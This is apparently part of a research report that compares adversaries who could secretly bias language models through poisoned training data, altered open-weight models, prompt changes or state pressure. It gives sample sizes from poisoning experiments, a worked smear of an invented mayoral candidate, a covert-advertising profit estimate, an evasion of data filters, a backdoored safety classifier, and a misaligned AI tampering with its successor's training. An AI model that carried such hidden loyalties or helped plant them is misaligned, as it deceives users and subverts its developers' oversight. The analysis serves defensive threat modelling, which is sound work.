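The adversaries with the most power over a model often also hold the best evidence about it. The table compares seven adversaries. It starts from the four routes that Naseh and colleagues list, separates companies that build models from those that only host them, and adds states and data suppliers.

In the last column, "documented" means someone did it outside a research project, "experiment" means researchers did it to test the idea, and "conjecture" means there is no published example of either.

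| Adversary | Access needed | Stage reached | Control over the result | Cost or amount of data in experiments | Traces left | Who could notice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | A job with rights to data, weights or prompts | Whatever the job covers | High, if colleagues let the work through | 400 poisoned pictures, $10 to $15 | Data, code and access logs | Colleagues, security staff | Documented for prompts, experiment for training |
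| Building company | Its own systems | All | Highest | Up to 100% of the fine-tuning data | Internal records, which it controls | Staff, outside testers, regulators | Documented for open prompt changes, experiment for training |
| Hosting company | An open-weight model | After the original release | High, for its own customers | No test of a planted bias | Answers that differ from the public model's | Customers with a trusted copy | Documented for altered models, conjecture for bias |
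| State acting through a company | Legal power over the company | All, through the company | Sets the aim, leaves the details to the company | 30 censored answers added to 1,000 ordinary examples | Published rules, but perhaps nothing for informal orders | Foreign researchers, users who compare models | Documented in China |
| Data supplier | A contract, or a dataset that developers adopt | Mostly post-training | Moderate, higher on obscure topics | 520 of 52,000 examples | Samples in a batch that the developer can trace | The developer's reviewers | Experiment |
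| Publisher of altered models | An open-weight model and an upload account | After the original release | Complete over the copy, none over who uses it | One false fact, with no training data | A public file and an account | Anyone who compares it with the original | Experiment, including a public upload |
| Web writer | A web page | Pre-training | Low | 250 documents for gibberish, 6,400 articles for a slant | Public pages, often in archives | Anyone who searches the web or an open dataset | Documented presence of state text, experiment on its effect |

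The amounts of data used in the experiments cannot be used to rank the routes by difficulty, because the experiments had different aims, such as making a model output gibberish after a trigger or criticize a politician.

### Control, secrecy and reach

More access generally gives more precise control, mainly because the adversary can see the result and try again. A company can train a model, test it and retrain it if the bias is too weak or too obvious. A data supplier has to wait for the finished model and guess what the developer did with the data. Someone who publishes text on the web may never learn whether a crawler collected it.

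A builder gains only a limited advantage from having no reviewers to get past. Das and colleagues point out that a builder can use examples that would look odd to anyone checking the data, such as a normal answer with a slanted one attached. In their tests, such examples raised the average negativity score of their strongest attack from 0.37 to 0.48, but the averages for the other four attacks stayed the same or fell.

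Companies and states need less secrecy than the others, because an owner can order staff to add slanted examples and a state can put its demand into a law. Some don't hide the bias from users either. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with a loyalty that a developer declares openly, for example in a published specification of its model's behaviour. These checks seem less likely to work where the state that demands the bias also controls the press and the regulator.

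Most of the documented cases involve adversaries with little need for secrecy. China publishes its rules, Musk announced changes to Grok on his own social network, and Chinese newspapers print state scripts. An insider or vendor who succeeded in secret would not appear in the last column, so the lack of documented cases is weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

Web writers have little control but can reach several models at once. Suppose a writer has a 10% chance of biasing each of five developers' models, and an insider has a 50% chance of biasing one. On average, each affects half a model:

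*5 × 0.1 = 1 × 0.5 = 0.5*

If the writer had an independent 10% chance of biasing each of five models, the probability of biasing at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The chances probably aren't independent, because developers use some of the same public archives and similar filters. That would make the writer more likely to bias several models or none. A law can also apply to every provider in a country, and a vendor may sell the same data to several developers.

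As a defence, Banerjee and Aarne suggest that a government buy models from several developers and have staff use them to check each other's work. This should help against an insider at one company, but less against a writer whose pages all the developers collected for training.

One person may be able to bias a model during training. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1, and that this text let users bypass the model's safety restrictions. However, their source is an account that the researcher co-wrote, and the aim was to bypass restrictions, not to slant the model's opinions.

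### One candidate, four routes

Suppose Nora Lindqvist is running for mayor of Port Ansel, an invented city, and a popular chatbot describes her unfavourably in 10% of its answers about her. A supporter of her rival wants to raise that to 30%. Few web pages mention Lindqvist, so this should be easier than biasing answers about a president, but the bias has to reach voters before the election.

If the supporter is an engineer at the developer, they could add slanted answers about Lindqvist to the post-training data. A colleague may ask why a general chatbot needs so many examples about one city's mayor. The model may also learn something broader than the engineer intended. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* describes models that gave answers endorsing violence and the enslavement of humans by AIs after researchers fine-tuned them on insecure code. Similarly, training on slanted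 answers about Lindqvist might bias the model against her whole party, which testers would be more likely to notice. The company may also postpone the release until after the election, and the engineer cannot object without giving a reason.

If the supporter owns the company, staff can prepare the data openly among themselves, test the model and correct it in time. But one of them may tell a journalist, or Lindqvist's campaign may compare the chatbot with competing ones. Regulators may take an interest too. PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the US Federal Trade Commission asked for public comments on the subject in July 2026. Even the owner may not get exactly the result they intended, as the changes to Grok's prompt showed.

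A vendor that sells example answers has a good opportunity to bias the model only if the developer orders material on local politics, because answers about Lindqvist would stand out in a batch about cooking. The developer may also discard the batch or outweigh it with other vendors' data. But filters are not a reliable defence. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment, Phantom Transfer, in which a judging model given an exact description of the attack still failed to remove the poisoned samples.

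The vendor's staff may attract attention for other reasons. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Contractors Hired To Humanise ChatGPT Were Caught Using AI* (2026) describes contractors who lost their jobs or projects for using AI tools despite a ban. A vendor can probably enforce a rule about tools more easily than one about opinions.

A web writer can publish critical pages about Lindqvist immediately, but cannot make a developer train on them before the election. Training Olmo 3 took about 56 days in all, and a commercial developer also needs time for tests before release. A crawler may also miss the pages, a filter may reject them, or the local newspaper's reports may outweigh them.

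Until a developer trains on the pages, a chatbot can use them only if it finds them through web search, which the provider can influence. Princeton researchers studied this during the November 2026 US midterms. *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (CITP Blog, 2026) reports that, before the election, 78% of ChatGPT's answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, a source of official voting information that OpenAI had built into the product. About a week after the election, none of its answers did.

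Lindqvist's campaign could ask the chatbot about her, but would struggle to establish what a normal answer looks like. In a test described in CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 users asked ChatGPT the same questions from their own accounts. When ChatGPT could use its memory of earlier conversations, its answers moved very slightly towards the user's party, by 0.10 standard deviations. A campaign worker might therefore see slightly kinder answers about Lindqvist than an undecided voter would. The researchers also criticise audits that send questions through an API, because the products voters use differ substantially from the models behind them.

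Answers can also change quickly without any sign of an adversary. Before the election, ChatGPT clearly recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers to voting-advice questions. In the later test it did so in 34 of 616, and most of these answers favoured Democrats. The later questions asked whom the user *should have* voted for, which may explain part of the rise. If the campaign found a similar change in answers about Lindqvist, that alone would not be evidence that someone had planted a bias.

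### Lists by route and lists by actor

Banerjee and Aarne sort adversaries by who they are rather than by how they reach the model. They name nation states, insiders, terrorist groups and misaligned AI systems, which have goals their developers did not intend. A misaligned system that helped train its successor might tamper with the training to pass on its goals.

The table gives their assessment of each actor and matches it to the four-way list.

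| Actor | Likelihood of an attack | Access | Routes in the four-way list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nation state | Highest | Hacking, recruited staff, suppliers, deception of employees | All four |
| Insider | Moderate | Direct access to data and training systems | Insider |
| Terrorist group | Moderate, with a lower chance of success | Public datasets | Web pages, possibly altered models |
| Misaligned AI system | Probably not yet able, perhaps soon | Direct access to data and training systems | Closest to the insider |

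A state can use any route, so a developer that wants to protect itself against states has to defend every route. But a defence of one route, such as requiring a second person to approve new training data, works against anyone who uses that route.

Neither list is complete. A data vendor and an AI system acting on its own fit only loosely among the four routes. Banerjee and Aarne do not list companies as adversaries, although a company that secretly slants its own model with the board's approval has more access than any actor they list. They discuss a chief executive who subverts a model, but treat that person as an insider.

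### How well the ranking holds up

Banerjee and Aarne put nation states first because of their motives, resources and history. That history consists of operations against other targets, such as nuclear programmes and industrial control systems, so it is only indirect evidence about AI models.

Much of the evidence about political bias also involves states, but neither China's rules and newspaper scripts nor Russia's imitation encyclopaedias require an attack on an AI developer. Banerjee and Aarne expect the risk of exposure to restrain states, since an operation against an American company could damage diplomatic relations or provoke retaliation. A state risks much less by publishing its own opinions. Waight and colleagues conclude that their findings give states and other powerful institutions more reason to use media control to influence models.

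Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* instead considers leaders within AI projects the greatest source of risk from secret loyalties, especially if they have replaced their employees with AI systems loyal to them. The two rankings may be compatible, because Banerjee and Aarne rank actors by how likely they are to attack, while Forethought is concerned with an attack that could end in a coup. An executive might be less likely than a foreign intelligence service to attempt an attack, but more dangerous because fewer people could intervene. Neither ranking is based on a count of known cases.

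The rating for terrorist groups has the weakest support. Banerjee and Aarne expect such groups to try crude poisoning of public datasets. Pliny's case suggests that a skilled individual can do this, but it is not evidence that any terrorist group wants to. Banerjee and Aarne's doubts about what AI systems can do may also go out of date quickly, as they expect.

### Whether bias injection pays

Banerjee and Aarne leave criminals and other financially motivated groups off their list because ransomware, stolen data and stolen model weights offer better returns. They do consider one scheme for profit, in which an attacker buys shares, biases a model used by financial firms in favor of those shares, and sells if the firms follow the model's advice and push up the price. They think this would rarely be worth the effort, because the model's influence on traders is unpredictable, regulators watch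 for unusual trades, and the attacker would have to time the bias correctly.

This argument is convincing for criminals with nothing to sell. It is less convincing for the covert advertising that Naseh and colleagues propose as a use of their attack. A seller can profit from many small purchases without timing the bias precisely. For the invented bicycle maker Veldra, a rough estimate is:

*extra profit = relevant questions × rise in recommendation rate × share who buy as a result × profit per bicycle*

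Suppose people ask the chatbot 100,000 questions a year about cycling in the rain, and the share of answers that recommend a Veldra rises from 4% to 62%. If one extra recommendation in 100 leads to a sale with a profit of $200, Veldra gains

100,000 × 0.58 × 0.01 × $200 = $116,000 a year.

With only 1,000 such questions, the gain would be $1,160, which would hardly justify bribing a contractor. The share of people who buy is also a guess, because the e-book experiment did not involve a purchase of this size.

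Some resellers also seem to profit from secretly substituting one model for another. Nobody is known to have planted a bias in the substitutes, but the practice arguably counts as an integrity failure under Banerjee and Aarne's definition, which covers secret changes that could compromise a system's output. Their judgement therefore seems reasonable for criminal gangs that target leading models, but too broad if applied to everyone with a financial motive.

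### Combined adversaries

Forethought's list of attackers includes outsiders, insiders, misaligned AI systems, and combinations of these. The simplest combination is a state that recruits an employee. The employee has access and knows which checks colleagues perform, and the state can provide money and technical help. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that their categories of state and insider overlap in this case. Recruitment also creates risks for the attackers, because the employee may confess or a security service may notice the contact.

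A hacker can also make the web writer's method more reliable. Banerjee and Aarne open their report with an invented case set in 2028, in which Chinese operatives break into an AI company, learn how its data filters work and then publish text that will pass them. The operatives want the model to write insecure computer code, but people with a political aim could combine hacking and publishing in the same way. The company would need to protect its filters from theft as well as improve them.

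An adversary might also spread poisoned data across several training stages. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that data split between pre-training and post-training may look harmless at each stage. If separate teams check the two datasets, each could approve its own.

An adversary could also target the tools that check a model. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment by Bowers and colleagues (2026) in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, a model that screens another model's inputs or outputs. The paper therefore recommends that governments obtain their evaluation tools independently of the systems under test.

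### Cases between the categories

The US government launched a chatbot on America.gov on September 29, 2026. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the chatbot first contradicted President Trump's false claim that he won the 2020 election, then stopped answering certain political questions, although it still debunked some of his other claims. The change led to speculation that the administration had interfered. If it did, the state acted as the provider itself rather than instructing another provider. The change took no more than two days, which suggests a new prompt or filter rather than retraining.

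The adversary in Das and colleagues' experiments also fits two rows of the table, as both the builder of a model and the publisher of an altered one.

In other cases, the bias may have had no adversary. Waight and colleagues use the term "institutional influence" for the effect institutions have on models by shaping how training data are produced, whether or not anyone plans to bias them. xAI described Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions as unintended. Contractors who secretly use a chatbot to rate answers could pass its biases on to another model, even if they only want to finish sooner.

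This distinction also matters in American politics. After the 2026 midterm elections, Vice President JD Vance claimed that the creators of nearly every powerful model, except possibly Musk, were extremely progressive and would "embed their worldview" in their models' answers. The New Republic's opinion piece *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well* objects that there is "zero evidence" of companies secretly doing this, and that Musk is the one who has changed his chatbot's answers to match his politics.

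The published studies of bias injection support the objection, since none documents a company that secretly trained its politics into a model. But developers could also pass on their views unintentionally by rewarding answers that seem sensible to them.
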